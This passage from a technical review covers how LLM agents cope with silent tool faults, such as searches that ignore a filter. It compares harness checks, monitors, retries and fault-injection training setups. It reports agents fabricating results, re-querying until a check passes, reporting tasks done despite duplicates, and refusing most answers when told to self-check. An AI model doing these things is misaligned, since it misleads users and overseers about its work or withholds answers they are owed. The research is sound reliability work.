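The form of the instruction matters too. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* compared three versions on the same 688 items. Adding a general instruction to verify results reduced dishonest answers to 6.5%. Replacing the original instruction to rely on the tool's value with one to verify it reduced them to 4.5%. Making the model write either "OK" or "FAILED" before its answer reduced them to 0.9%. Both this last version and the compulsory second look require a specific step at a set point. Kraishan's instruction was a single line at the start of a long task, which an agent could ignore without consequence. Kraishan tested it only on the two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, so the result doesn't show that such a line never works.

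Several of the positive results don't account for the harm from false alarms. Zhu and colleagues used their warning only on tasks with faults. Every tool reply in the *Fabrication After Tool Failure* benchmark was unusable, so a model that always wrote "FAILED" would have scored perfectly. The harm varied in the studies that measured it. The second look led each Claude model to reject a correct result in one of 31 fault-free trials, but it didn't reduce final accuracy. Yang and colleagues also told six models to compare search results with their own knowledge. This reduced the adoption of wrong results more than the instruction to verify them did, but it lowered accuracy with correct results from 94.2% to 90.9%.

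Agents can be too sceptical even without such an instruction. *When to Trust Tools?* (2026) tested four models on four datasets. In every combination of model and dataset, at least 15% of the errors occurred because the model ignored a correct tool result and kept to its own reasoning. An instruction that makes an agent doubt everything a little more would add to these errors, and to the 255 false alarms in the example with 1,000 results.

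Greater suspicion alone would not help an agent detect the fault behind the catalogue's count of 90 frozen liver samples, because nothing about the number looks wrong. The agent would have to repeat the search without the storage filter, which the instructions in these experiments didn't suggest.

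## Checks outside the agent

After every call, the harness can repeat the search without one of its filters, whether or not the agent thinks to. It can also compare the results in code and keep a doubtful number out of the model's context. Dip and colleagues built a harness called SilentGuard that does all of this. Its invariant checks test properties that any correct result must have, so it doesn't need to know the right answer.

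### Testing a count with two more queries

Suppose 120 records in a catalogue meet condition A, and 30 of them also meet condition B. The other 90 meet A but not B. When an agent asks how many records meet both conditions, SilentGuard sends two more queries, one for "A and not B" and one for A alone. The count returned to the agent and the count for "A and not B" should add up to the count for A, as they do here (30 + 90 = 120).

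If the service ignores B, all three queries return 120. The sum is then 240 instead of 120, so the check fails.

Let F be a query with conditions C₁ to Cₖ, let Fᵢ be the same query without condition Cᵢ, and let N be the count that the service returns. Then N(F) + N(Fᵢ and not Cᵢ) = N(Fᵢ). SilentGuard tests this equation for every condition, because testing only the last one could miss an ignored filter earlier in the query. With three conditions, this takes six extra queries.

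The same sum exposes some other faults, but not all of them:

| Fault | A and B | A and not B | A | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 90 | 120 | Passes |
| Ignores B | 120 | 120 | 120 | Fails (240) |
| Never reports more than 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | Fails (10) |
| Adds 1 to every count | 31 | 91 | 121 | Fails (122) |
| Compares only the start of B's value | 42 | 78 | 120 | Passes, though 42 is wrong |

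In the last row, a search for "frozen" might also match 12 samples marked "frozen-thawed". The search for "not frozen" then leaves out the same 12, so the two counts still add up correctly.

The check assumes that every record either meets a condition or doesn't, but a record with a blank storage field may appear in neither count. Live data can also change between queries. The sum was correct for all 25 live queries that Dip and colleagues tried, which is a small sample.

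The nearest cloud counterpart to SilentGuard is OmegaGen, which generates watchdogs from a program's code and must prevent their test writes from doing harm. SilentGuard only repeats searches, so it needs neither the tool's code nor protection against harmful writes.

If a tool returns a list, the harness can check that every record matches the filter and that none appears twice. If a service lists the parameters it accepts, the harness can reject a request that uses any other. Dip and colleagues read the documentation of 84 operations in 13 public services and found that 61 allowed at least one exact check of the result. Most of the operations that fetch a single record by its identifier allowed none.

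### Release, warn or withhold

SilentGuard also uses checks learned from past results, and these can raise false alarms. When a result fails any check, the harness repeats the call and releases the new result if it passes. If the new result also fails, the harness's response depends on the check's estimated false-alarm rate, 1/(n + 2), where n is the number of fault-free examples in which the property being checked held. For an exact check, SilentGuard sets the rate to zero.

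If a failed check has a rate of 1% or less, SilentGuard withholds the value. Otherwise it shows the value with a warning. A property that held in 18 examples has a rate of 5%, so it can trigger only a warning. SilentGuard would withhold a value only if the property had held in at least 98 examples, and the best-supported learned check in the experiments had 52.

After withholding a count, the harness prompts the agent to search differently or report that the count can't be determined. If the agent answers with an unchecked number, the harness rejects it. After two rejections, the harness reports that the count can't be determined. The run then stops instead of returning a wrong result, just as Schneider's paired processors stopped when their outputs differed.

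### Silent faults in 15 public services

Dip and colleagues tested whether such faults occur in practice by sending each of 15 public research services an unfiltered query, a correctly filtered query, and two or three queries with a plausible mistake in the filter's name. Ten services answered at least one of the misnamed queries with status 200 and the full unfiltered count. ChEMBL, a database of drug-like molecules, returned 2,921,148 records instead of 4,225, about 691 times as many. iNaturalist, a database of wildlife sightings, had the smallest error, returning 18,185 records instead of 11,212.

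Three services also ignored a filter when its value contained a typo, such as an impossible date. ClinicalTrials.gov rejected both kinds of mistake but silently shortened pages that were too long. Counting it, 11 of the 15 services had at least one silent fault. The researchers chose the mistakes, so the figures don't show how often agents make them.

Changing the filter's value and checking whether the count changed exposed 26 of the 28 misnamed filters that the services ignored. This test or the sum of counts caught each of the 15 misspelled values, and neither raised a false alarm on the correctly spelled versions.

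### Fewer wrong answers, and fewer answers

The main test of SilentGuard used 36 questions about a catalogue of 400 invented records. The researchers added one of six faults to the catalogue's server, and the fault affected every call. These are the averages for seven open-weight models:

| | No check | SilentGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, with a fault | 74.0% | 1.7% |
| Correct, with a fault | 16.4% | 2.4% |
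| "Cannot be determined", with a fault | 9.6% | 95.8% |
| Correct, without a fault | 84.9% | 84.9% |

On three frontier models, all versions of GPT-5.6, wrong answers fell from 70.2% to 0.5%. SilentGuard made no extra model calls, but a run with a fault took the open-weight models 18.9 seconds instead of 9.2 and used almost three times as many tokens.

SilentGuard avoided wrong answers by abstaining in almost every case, and how many correct answers are lost as a result depends on how often faults occur. If a quarter of tasks had a fault, Dip and colleagues calculate that agents with SilentGuard would answer 67% of all tasks and get 3.3% of those answers wrong. Without it, they would answer 90% and get 24.6% of those answers wrong. In 1,000 tasks, that is about 650 correct answers and 20 wrong ones with SilentGuard, compared with 680 correct and 220 wrong without it. Most users would probably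 accept 30 fewer correct answers to avoid 200 wrong ones.

The agents recovered much more often on nine of the public services, where Dip and colleagues changed one filter name in each service's documentation. Without SilentGuard, the open-weight models then gave a wrong count 89.8% of the time. SilentGuard reduced this to 21.3% and raised correct answers from 3.5% to 69.5%. The check for unknown parameters accounted for nearly all of the reduction in wrong counts, since it left only 21.0% wrong when used alone. It blocks the misnamed filter and lists the names that the service accepts, so the agent can correct the query.

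That check misses filters placed inside a search string, and four services that work this way accounted for most of the remaining errors. It also failed when the documentation gave the right parameter but the wrong date format. With that check alone, the agents' answers were wrong every time. The full harness reduced the share of wrong answers to 20.0%, but only 2.9% of answers were correct.

The 1.7% also applies only to faults that SilentGuard was designed to catch. After finalising the method, the researchers wrote six new faults and ran the harness on them without a model. Wrong answers fell only from 61.1% to 24.5%, and correct answers fell from 38.9% to 19.0%. All remaining wrong answers came from two faults, one that matched related forms of a word and one that counted some records twice. SilentGuard also withheld many correct counts. With one paging fault, the service's count was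 right in 27 of 36 cases, but the extra queries gave inconsistent results, so the harness withheld all 36.

### Rules learned from clean runs

A weather report or a flight price has no obvious sum to check. For such tools, *Outcome Monitors* describes a detector that learns rules from fault-free runs. For each tool, a program collects past calls and results and keeps as a rule any property that held every time, if there are enough examples. A rule that a number is positive requires at least three results, and a rule that two fields fit a linear formula requires at least four. Other rules cover missing fields, unfamiliar categories, dates in the wrong order, and details that should match the request, such as a flight number.

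The program derived 15,041 rules from 400 fault-free runs of ToolMaze tasks in under two seconds. It never tested a task with rules learned from that same task. On the difficult tasks, the rules caught 79.6% of silent faults and raised a false alarm on 1.39% of correct results.

Like Perseus, the program learns what is normal from past records, so if a search has always ignored a filter, the program would not flag its inflated counts.

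When a result breaks a rule, the detector leaves the result in place and adds a note naming the broken rule and the tools that could do the same step. The agent then decides what to do next. With four models on 80 difficult ToolMaze tasks, the notes raised completion from 10.9% (35 of 320 attempts) to 28.1% (90 of 320). A fifth model, tested separately, completed 5 of 80 tasks without the notes and 20 with them.

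To find out which part of the note helped, the researchers attached a general warning to every tool result, with or without the list of alternative tools:

| Added to each result | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 29 of 114 |
| Warning | 30 of 114 |
| Warning and alternative tools | 43 of 114 |

Naming the alternatives therefore produced the improvement. In a separate comparison, details about the broken rule made no measurable difference, though the test was too small to rule out a moderate effect. The benefit of the list also differed between the two models. The full note raised completion from 12 to 24 tasks with one model, but only from 17 to 19 with the other.

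The detector did worse on faults modelled on the incidents in Wu's assistant, catching about 46% of them. It caught most errors in structured values but few errors inside plausible text, and none of the eight results that the researchers had cut short. The notes didn't change task completion in this test, partly because agents finished about two-thirds of these tasks despite the faults. Notes can also do harm. On 114 fault-free attempts, the agents completed five tasks only with the notes and another five only without them.

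### Why advice helped in one test and barely in the other

Dip and colleagues also tried giving advice, and it hardly reduced wrong answers. After a count failed SilentGuard's check, they compared four responses on the seven open-weight models:

| Response to a failed check | Wrong | Correct | Cannot be determined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn | 70.1% | 14.1% | 15.9% |
| Warn and name other tools | 37.2% | 9.8% | 52.9% |
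| Warn and allow the agent to abstain | 18.2% | 5.0% | 76.8% |
| Withhold the count | 1.7% | 2.4% | 95.8% |

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because a method can more than double a low completion rate while most attempts still fail. *Outcome Monitors* counts completed tasks, and 230 of the 320 attempts with notes (about 72%) still failed.

The tasks also differed in what agents could do about a fault. In the ToolMaze tests, 91.5% of the notes listed at least two possible actions, and agents used a listed alternative as their next step about half the time. In the catalogue tests, only one catalogue held the records, and the fault affected every call to it. Naming other tools in these tests led agents to abstain more often, and correct answers became less common.

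The experiments also differed in whether agents had permission to abstain. The ToolMaze prompt told agents to stop and report a step they couldn't complete, whether or not they received notes, while the catalogue questions asked for a number. When Dip and colleagues told agents that they could answer "cannot be determined", wrong answers after a warning fell from 70.1% to 18.2%, though the rate ranged from 0% to 59% across models. With a similar prompt but no warning from the harness, 73.3% of answers were wrong, so permission helped only when the agent also had evidence of a fault.

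Dip and colleagues' own tests of the learned rules are the best evidence that results depend on the task. On ToolMaze, adding the rules and notes to a checklist raised success with silent faults from 23.2% to 32.7%. On the catalogue questions, the same method left 72.2% of answers wrong, because it raised an alarm in only 3.5% of the runs with a fault. A wrong count of liver samples, for example, is still a positive whole number in the right field, so it breaks none of the rules.

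Agents often ignored warnings, even those based on good evidence. Dip and colleagues gave the results of SilentGuard's extra queries to a second model, which judged whether each count was trustworthy. The judge flagged 82.4% of runs with a fault, but the agents reported the flagged count anyway in 77.4% of those runs. When the harness blocked the flagged counts, only 6.1% of answers were wrong. Blocking didn't help when the judge saw only the original reply, and 70.8% of answers were still wrong.

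Stronger models didn't respond to warnings consistently either. With a warning, wrong answers fell from 89.4% to 11.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol but rose from 59.0% to 63.2% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Telling the three GPT-5.6 models to run the check themselves cut wrong answers to 4.5%, but their accuracy on questions without a fault fell from 92.1% to 20.4%, apparently because they mostly refused to answer.

It also matters whether the agent can still see a count that failed the check. In one version, the harness accepted only counts that passed but left failed ones visible, and the GPT-5.6 models gave wrong answers 33.9% of the time. With the open-weight models, about half of the wrong answers came from agents that kept changing the query until some count passed. That count was correct for the new query but didn't answer the user's question.

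### Checking the final answer

Kaynar and colleagues put their main check at the end of the task. Their Monitor uses Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model than any of the agents it supervised. Once an error has appeared, it reviews each step and can send the agent up to five corrections. It then applies up to four checks to the final answer:

1. Code looks for the answer's main values in the tool results and objects if none of them appears there.
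2. If the answer has no value to check, the Monitor asks the agent to restate it.
3. For a sum, average or count, code repeats the calculation from the rows that the agent retrieved. This happens before any objection from the first check, because a correct total may not appear in the tool results.
4. The model judges whether the agent has answered a different question.

The agent can revise its answer once after an objection, so a false alarm needn't ruin a correct answer. The researchers used code for the check because an earlier version, which asked a model whether the answer was made up, did little better than chance. Of that version's 118 objections, 46 were to wrong answers and 39 were to correct ones.

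With the Monitor, correct answers in runs with a fault rose from 45.6% to 56.3%, and fabrication fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. Claude Haiku 4.5 also fabricated less, but its rate of correct answers fell by 5.7 percentage points. The supervision added an average of 6.4 model calls to each run.

The Monitor helped least with partial data, where fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. Without the fourth check, fabrication was 40.7%, so the checks in code didn't help. When an agent has added up only half of a revenue table, repeating the sum on the same rows gives the same wrong total. Schneider's paired processors have the same limitation, since they will agree on the wrong output if both receive the same wrong input.

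Partial data also doesn't by itself trigger the Monitor's review of the agent's steps, because the tool doesn't report an error. The Monitor never acted in 224 of 324 runs with this fault. A separate row count could expose the missing half, as long as the tool didn't cut that result short too.

*Agent Lifecycle Toolkit (ALTK)* (Wright, Tsay and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler check, part of a set of add-ons for agents from IBM researchers. After a tool call, a model reads the user's request and the tool's reply and judges whether the tool did what the user wanted. It looks for replies that have status 200 but contain text such as "Service under maintenance". On a set of database questions, the check nearly doubled the average share of questions that agents at least partly completed. It is useful when the reply contains signs of failure, but a reply that gives only a count of 90 has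 none.

### Agents that review one another

MeshHeal, the network of agents that Chen and colleagues built, most closely resembles the cloud systems. Like Panorama, it uses evidence from a component's neighbours, and like IASO, it isolates the component that does much worse than its peers. Neighbours score each agent's work from 0 to 1, and MeshHeal uses these scores to decide which agent to isolate.

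For each type of task, MeshHeal subtracts the agent's score from the average score of healthy neighbours with the same ability. It averages the last eight of these shortfalls and calls the result x. It then compares x with the neighbours' own average shortfalls, using their median m and 25th percentile p:

z = (x − m) / (m − p)

MeshHeal divides by m − p, or by 0.1 if m − p is smaller than that. If m is 0 and p is −0.1, an agent with an average shortfall of 0.15 has a z of 1.5, and one with an average shortfall of 0.8 has a z of 8.

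The agent goes on a watch list when z is 1.2 or above. It keeps working, but two reviewers must check everything it produces. If z is at least 2 twice in a row, the others stop giving it work. An isolated agent can't show that it has recovered, so after ten tasks it becomes eligible for a trial task, which two reviewers also check. It returns to the watch list when z falls below 2, and to normal work after a later result below 1.2.

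Chen and colleagues tested this on 630 mathematics problems with six agents, two of which got worse and later recovered. MeshHeal isolated one after an average of 8 tasks and the other after 12, and kept both out of ordinary work until they recovered. It took about 45 tasks to readmit each one. IASO also takes longer to clear a machine than to mark it as suspect, though its delays are measured in minutes rather than tasks.

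MeshHeal reached 83.9% accuracy in the main comparison, using 51,000 tokens per task. Symphony, the best alternative, used 115,000 and scored slightly lower. Symphony has several groups of agents work on each problem and then vote, whereas MeshHeal adds reviewers mainly when work looks doubtful.

Comparing agents with their peers also prevented false alarms. With one pair of models, a fixed limit on scores isolated all four healthy agents along with the two degraded ones, while peer comparison isolated only the degraded two. Alibaba had the same problem with fixed limits on its drives.

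The individual corrections were less precise. An audit of 64 final answers that reviewers decided to rework found that half were already correct. The reviewers fixed 15 of the 32 wrong answers and made one of the correct ones wrong.

The test made degraded agents easy to recognise by swapping a model of about 120 billion parameters for one of 1 billion. Reviewers scored their work 0.08 on average, compared with 0.89 for healthy agents. Two healthy agents also remained for each ability. If all the agents with one ability degraded together, the average would fall too and none would stand out.

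### Calling the tool again

A harness can avoid judging results altogether by making every call twice and using the second result. Dip and colleagues tested this "blind retry" on ToolMaze, where it was the best method for temporary faults:

| Tasks completed | Without retry | Blind retry | SilentGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault on the first call only | 39.9% | 60.4% | 47.6% |
| Fault on every call | 25.6% | 27.0% | 24.4% |

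Blind retry made no difference when a service ignored a filter every time. On the public services with altered documentation, 89.5% of answers were still wrong. In ToolMaze, it also repeated an average of 2.36 bookings, payments or messages per run, compared with 0.24 for SilentGuard.

Even a retry after a visible timeout can duplicate an action. *RetryBench* (2026) distinguishes three possibilities: the request failed, it is still running, or it finished but its effect isn't visible yet. Retrying completes the task in the first case and creates a duplicate in the other two.

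A safer harness first checks whether the action has taken effect. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) tested this approach with one model on two simulated office tasks in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*. The check significantly reduced duplicates and left success rates about the same.

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested nine models on six simulated services and found a limit to this approach. When an action had finished and only the reply was lost, frontier models almost always checked first, and they created a duplicate in 0.5% of runs. When the first request was still on its way, the check found nothing and they created a duplicate in 56% of runs. Waiting longer doesn't fully solve the problem, because the first request can still arrive after the second unless the agent knows the longest possible delay.

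The usual remedy in distributed systems is an idempotency key, a label that stays the same each time a program repeats a request. The service carries out the request for each key at most once. When Li made keys available for every action that changed data, the share of runs with duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. The agents were poor at noticing duplicates and reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs that had one.

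### Repairing the result automatically

Dip and colleagues also let the harness replace a bad count with one calculated by another route, if that route passed its own check. In the example with 120 records, a harness could subtract the 90 that meet A but not B to get 30 without relying on the original query.

On the six faults the researchers designed it for, automatic repair recovered far more answers than SilentGuard did, with agents giving 57.3% correct answers and only 3.0% wrong ones. On the six new faults, however, the harness released 49 wrong repairs and marked them as verified.

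Most of these wrong repairs came from a fault in which part of the catalogue timed out. The service's own count was correct in 16 of 36 cases, but only 2 were correct after repair. The other 15 wrong repairs came from the fault that counted some records twice.

Whether to repair or abstain depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. For the known faults, Dip and colleagues calculate that repair is better unless one wrong answer outweighs about 44 correct ones. For the new faults, abstaining is better even if a wrong answer does slightly less harm than a correct one does good. An operator rarely knows in advance which faults a tool will have, so there is good reason to repair only those the harness can positively identify.

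### Faults that pass the checks

Some faults leave a tool's answers consistent with one another, so more queries to the same tool don't expose them:

| Fault | Why the counts still add up |
|---|---|
| The search uses last month's data | The old records add up as well |
| The same records are missing from every query | The remaining records add up |
| A filter matches too many values | "Not" leaves out the same extra records |
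| The service adjusts every answer to fit a false total | The answers agree by design |

Dip and colleagues built a service with the last fault, and the full check caught only 2.8% of its wrong answers. Learned rules wouldn't catch a false count that looks plausible, and reviewers who rely on the same service would get the same false count.

The agent can also send a valid query for the wrong thing, as when it searched for used cars instead of certified ones. Dip and colleagues examined 60 wrong answers that remained on public services with search strings. Checking the sum of counts would have caught 8 of them. In 14 others the agent dropped one of the user's conditions, and in the remaining 38 it wrote a different query with consistent results.

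Detecting a wrong query requires comparing it with what the user asked for. The harness needs an independent source, such as a second catalogue with its own data, to detect a service that is consistently wrong.

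## Training agents on silent faults

A harness can check a tool's results without changing the model, but developers can also train the model on tasks in which tools go wrong. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate recorded runs, often from a stronger model. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. With either method, the faults in the training environment largely determine what the model can learn about faults.

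### A fault specification

The cloud studies suggest seven properties that the designer of a training environment should set for each fault:

| Property | Possible settings | Finding from cloud systems |
|---|---|---|
| **Onset** | From the start, sudden or gradual | Slow devices usually worked normally at first, but some new machines were slow from the first day |
| **Duration** | One call, part of a task, or until repair | Slow faults in one GPU cluster lasted from under a minute to nearly ten hours |
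| **Intermittency** | Every call, random calls, or only certain kinds of call | One network lost large packets but delivered small ones |
| **Severity** | From slightly wrong to absurd | A bad cable slowed one connection a hundredfold, and a faulty card slowed another a millionfold |
| **Conversion** | None, or one kind of fault causes another | A dead power supply slowed the machines that shared it |
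| **Observers** | The monitor, the agent, another client or nobody | An Azure customer couldn't log in to a virtual machine that the monitor listed as healthy |
| **Independent evidence** | None, a related query or a second source | Some slow drives stood out only in comparison with others under the same load |

In most of these cases, a component stayed faulty and affected many requests. A simulated tool therefore needs hidden state that the environment stores between calls. If a search stops applying its storage filter, it should ignore that filter in every later query, including any the agent sends as a check.

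The training faults need to vary widely in severity, because a model trained only on absurd errors may learn to check only for absurd numbers. Real errors can be small. In Dip and colleagues' tests, typos in filter values on the wildlife database iNaturalist inflated counts by a factor of only 1.1 to 1.5.

The cloud studies don't show how common each setting should be, so a designer would have to choose the mix and test whether the results depend on it.

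### An example episode

Suppose a user needs 30 frozen kidney samples and 50 frozen liver samples, and asks an agent how many of each to order. The laboratory already has 25 frozen kidney samples and 20 frozen liver samples, so the right answer is 5 kidney and 30 liver. After the agent's first search, the environment changes the hidden state of the catalogue's search, which then accepts the storage filter but ignores it for the rest of the episode:

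| Call | Result the agent sees | True number |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen kidney samples | 25 | 25 |
| *Hidden change: the search stops applying the storage filter* | | |
| Frozen liver samples | 90 | 20 |
| Liver samples that are not frozen | 90 | 70 |
| All liver samples | 90 | 90 |
| Frozen liver samples on the freezer's stock list | 20 | 20 |

Every reply has status 200. The agent needs the two searches for frozen samples, but the last three calls are optional. The search returns 90 frozen and 90 unfrozen liver samples. Their sum, 180, doesn't match the total number of liver samples, so the search must be wrong. This check doesn't give the right number, but the agent can get it from the stock list, which a separate program keeps.

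The first search was correct, so an agent that tested the tool once at the start would have found no fault. The grader knows the true counts and can score the liver order without a language model as judge:

| Answer for liver | Reward |
|---|---|
| Order 30 | +1 |
| The number cannot be determined | 0 |
| Any other number, such as "order none" | −3 |

The episode also needs clean versions. In one, the search works and returns 20. In another, all 90 liver samples really are frozen, so the search correctly returns 90 and the agent should order none. Because the faulty search also returns 90, the agent can tell these two cases apart only by making further calls. In this second clean version, a search for unfrozen samples finds none, and 90 + 0 equals the total of 90.

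A designer should test the grader too. *DynaWeave* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that adds unexpected changes to existing agent tasks and adapts their graders to match. In its strict test, the new grader must reject a solution that the change should have made wrong and accept one that allows for the change. It must also give the same result as the original grader when the change is switched off. Here, the grader should reject "order none" when the fault is present and accept it when all 90 samples are frozen.

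### When answering pays

Let p be the agent's chance of being right, and let c be the penalty for a wrong answer. If a right answer earns 1, the expected reward for answering is p − c(1 − p), while abstaining earns 0. Answering therefore has a higher expected reward than abstaining only if p is greater than c/(1 + c). This threshold is 50% for c = 1, 75% for c = 3, and 90% for c = 9. If wrong answers carry no penalty, guessing is never worse than abstaining.

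Dip and colleagues compared harnesses with the same formula. With c = 3, the average reward for answers on the faulty catalogue is −2.06 for unguarded agents and −0.03 for agents with SilentGuard. The two would score about the same if the penalty for a wrong answer were only about a fifth of the reward for a correct one.

The best behaviour also depends on how often faults occur. The next table assumes that the agent makes no other mistakes, that its check detects every fault without false alarms, and that c = 3:

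| Episodes with a fault | Always accept the result | Check, then abstain if it fails | Check, then use a second source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 40% | −0.60 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 100% | −3.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

If no check or second source is available, the agent gets the most reward by accepting every result when fewer than 25% of episodes have a fault, and by always abstaining, even when the tool works, when more than 25% do. Training can move the agent from one policy to the other, but it can't help the agent recognise a fault that leaves no evidence. Such episodes are useful for testing how an agent behaves, but training on them can only teach it to guess or refuse.

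If every training episode has a fault, an agent that abstains without checking earns 0, the same as one that checks and then abstains. If a second source is always available, the agent can earn the full reward by ignoring the main tool. Clean episodes discourage both habits, because an agent that always abstains loses the reward for correct results, and a clean episode need not have a second source. Clean episodes matter because agents already object to many correct results, as Kraishan's trials showed.

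Realistic fault rates may be too low for training. At a 1% fault rate, checking and abstaining scores only 0.03 more than accepting everything. If the designer also deducts 0.05 for the time the extra queries take, accepting everything scores higher. A designer could train the agent at a higher fault rate, but would then need to test whether it is too suspicious at a realistic rate.

### Faults in published test sets

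Three published test sets cover parts of the specification. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) tested agents on scheduling, travel, customer support and shopping tasks with random tool faults. *AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to alter the user messages and tool outputs given to 24 models. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) applied 22 kinds of disturbance to 199 short tool-use tasks.

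| Test set | When tool faults occur | Silent tool faults | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReliabilityBench | At random, separately for each call | Partial, stale and empty replies | Faults that last from one call to the next |
| AgentNoiseBench | Early, middle or late in a task | Incomplete, wrong and misleading results | A faulty state that links related results |
| AgentRobustBench | On the first call | None | Any fault without an error message |

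Gupta borrowed the method from chaos engineering, in which engineers deliberately break parts of a running service to test the rest. In the main experiments, each call has a 17.5% chance of a fault, and 15% of faults return stale data, so the chance of a stale reply is about 2.6% and the chance of two in a row is about 0.07%. A server with last month's catalogue would keep returning old data, but in this simulation a second call would almost always fix the problem. An agent trained in this simulation could learn to retry without learning to look for another source.

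The results also provide little evidence about silent faults. When Gupta tested faults separately, agents succeeded in 98.75% of episodes with timeouts, 97.5% with partial replies and 93.75% with rate limits, where a tool refuses requests because it has received too many. Each figure comes from only 80 episodes, so the gap between timeouts and rate limits is four episodes. Gupta didn't test stale data separately. The heaviest fault setting includes a "cascading failure", the fault closest to conversion, but the experiments didn't use that setting.

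Wang and colleagues chose their noise more systematically. They refined the noise generator's instructions to harm one strong model's performance as much as possible while keeping the task solvable. This limit is useful for training because it excludes tasks that no agent could complete. Accuracy fell by 20.8% on average, and faults in the middle of a task usually did the most harm. Wang and colleagues suggest that by then agents commit to decisions based on what they have already learned, and so accept a bad result as fact.

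Failed calls did the most damage overall and incomplete results were relatively mild, but this varied by task. On delivery tasks, incomplete results reduced GPT-4.1's success rate from 48.6% to 42.9%. On shop and restaurant tasks, its success rate fell from 59% to 13% with incomplete results, but only to 41% with failed calls. A training set with only one kind of task could therefore give a poor idea of which faults matter.

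The generator alters one result at a time and doesn't have to keep the altered results consistent with each other. If it changes 20 to another plausible number, it won't produce the equal counts that reveal a discarded filter. Li and colleagues also point out that none of AgentNoiseBench's five categories of tool noise describes a discarded filter.

AgentRobustBench has six tool faults that occur at run time, all visible to the model, for instance as a timeout or a message that a parameter is no longer valid. Each affects only the first call, and a model earns full credit if it makes the correct call on its next turn. Zhou and colleagues based their disturbances on real bug reports and published studies. In one report they cite, a misleading filter description led a tool to return every record without warning. But the benchmark's misleading descriptions affect only which tool the model chooses,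 and none of its disturbances silently changes a result.

ToolMaze comes closer to the specification because its silent faults can affect every call and some tasks offer an alternative tool. None of the three sets above has a silent fault that starts partway through a task, persists, and gives consistent wrong answers to related queries. They also don't include a slow server that causes an incomplete count, or control which other clients could notice the fault.

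### Why a simulator hides a discarded filter

Training needs many repeatable runs, but live services change or break during training, so researchers have replaced them with simulators. Li and colleagues describe two: StableToolBench, which stores past replies and has a language model write new ones, and MirrorAPI, a model trained on requests and replies from more than 7,000 services. They object that a simulator follows a tool's documentation, which won't mention that the tool discards a filter.

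The real people-search tool ignored the misformatted company size "51-200" and returned the unfiltered total. A simulator would probably interpret the value correctly and generate a plausible filtered count, or reject it. To reproduce the fault, it would have to ignore a value it could interpret and repeat the exact unfiltered total. A model trained on recorded traffic could learn to do this, but only if the recordings contained enough malformed requests and matching requests without the filter.

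A designer can avoid the problem by writing the fault into an ordinary program with its own data. Dip and colleagues did this with their catalogue. Its server drops the filter condition before counting, so related answers show the same fault without a script for each one. The server also reports which fault is active, and the test won't start if the wrong one is. The catalogue returns only counts, because an agent that could see the records could check the filter by reading them.

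Some of the catalogue's faults may still be unrealistic, because Dip and colleagues observed only some of them in live services and modelled the others on known types of bug.

### Training on faults with error messages

Only one of the four training experiments below, by Dip and colleagues, used silent tool faults in training. DynaWeave's developers trained their models on other kinds of change, then tested them on silent tool faults. Zhou and colleagues neither trained nor tested their models on these faults.

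*PALADIN* (2025) trains agents on examples of recovery from explicit tool errors. It compares these agents with four alternatives: an untrained model, one trained only on successful runs, one trained on pairs of errors and corrections, and one that can look up recovery instructions 70% of the time. According to the paper, the model trained only on successful runs works well until a tool fails and then can't recover, because its examples never included a failure.

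Zhou and colleagues used domain randomisation, a method from robotics in which training varies the environment widely so that real conditions seem less unfamiliar. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters by reinforcement learning on almost 4,000 altered examples, with changes such as typing errors, duplicate tools and misleading tool descriptions. They left out errors at run time to see whether the training would carry over to them. These are the results for models with the same starting point:

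| Training | Correct on clean tasks | Correct after a run-time error |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 60.8% | 37.1% |
| Supervised, clean examples | 59.8% | 2.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, clean examples | 63.8% | 32.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, half altered | 65.8% | 42.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, all altered | 64.3% | 41.2% |

Zhou and colleagues report that the fully altered training closed about 27% of the gap between clean tasks and tasks with run-time errors. Their model lost 23.1 points after an error, compared with 31.5 for a model given supervised training on clean examples. But the original model lost only 23.7 points, so most of the improvement undid damage from the clean training. The new model was also about four points more accurate after an error than the original. The damage from clean training is a strong argument for including some faults.

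The new model recovered more often mainly because it was more likely to make a second call after an error. It failed in 702 of the 1,194 attempts that hit a run-time error, compared with 808 for the model trained on clean examples. It made no second call in about 240 cases, down from 380, but made a wrong second call in about 460, up from 428. Calling again wouldn't help with a search that always ignores a filter.

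### DynaWeave's results on silent faults

DynaWeave comes closest to how the specification treats onset and observers. It can start a change after a particular action, at a simulated time or at random, and it can notify the agent fully, partly or not at all. For example, another guest might take a hotel room just after the agent checks that it is free. But most of the silent changes it describes happen in the world, and the tools still report them correctly. The agent can learn that the room is gone by checking again, but it can't detect a broken search that way because the search returns the same wrong answer.

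Yang and colleagues collected 2,095 successful runs by a larger model in 36 such environments and used them for supervised fine-tuning of three Qwen3.5 models. They then tested the models on ToolMaze. The figures for explicit errors below are averages over temporary and permanent faults:

| Model | Training | No fault | Explicit errors | Temporary silent faults | Permanent silent faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
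| 2B | Before | 42.5% | 19.3% | 5.8% | 4.3% |
| 2B | After | 53.3% | 36.1% | 7.0% | 9.5% |
| 4B | Before | 57.3% | 34.6% | 9.0% | 6.8% |
| 4B | After | 65.0% | 40.8% | 8.5% | 11.5% |
| 9B | Before | 64.8% | 44.0% | 7.5% | 10.0% |
| 9B | After | 66.3% | 44.1% | 14.8% | 10.3% |

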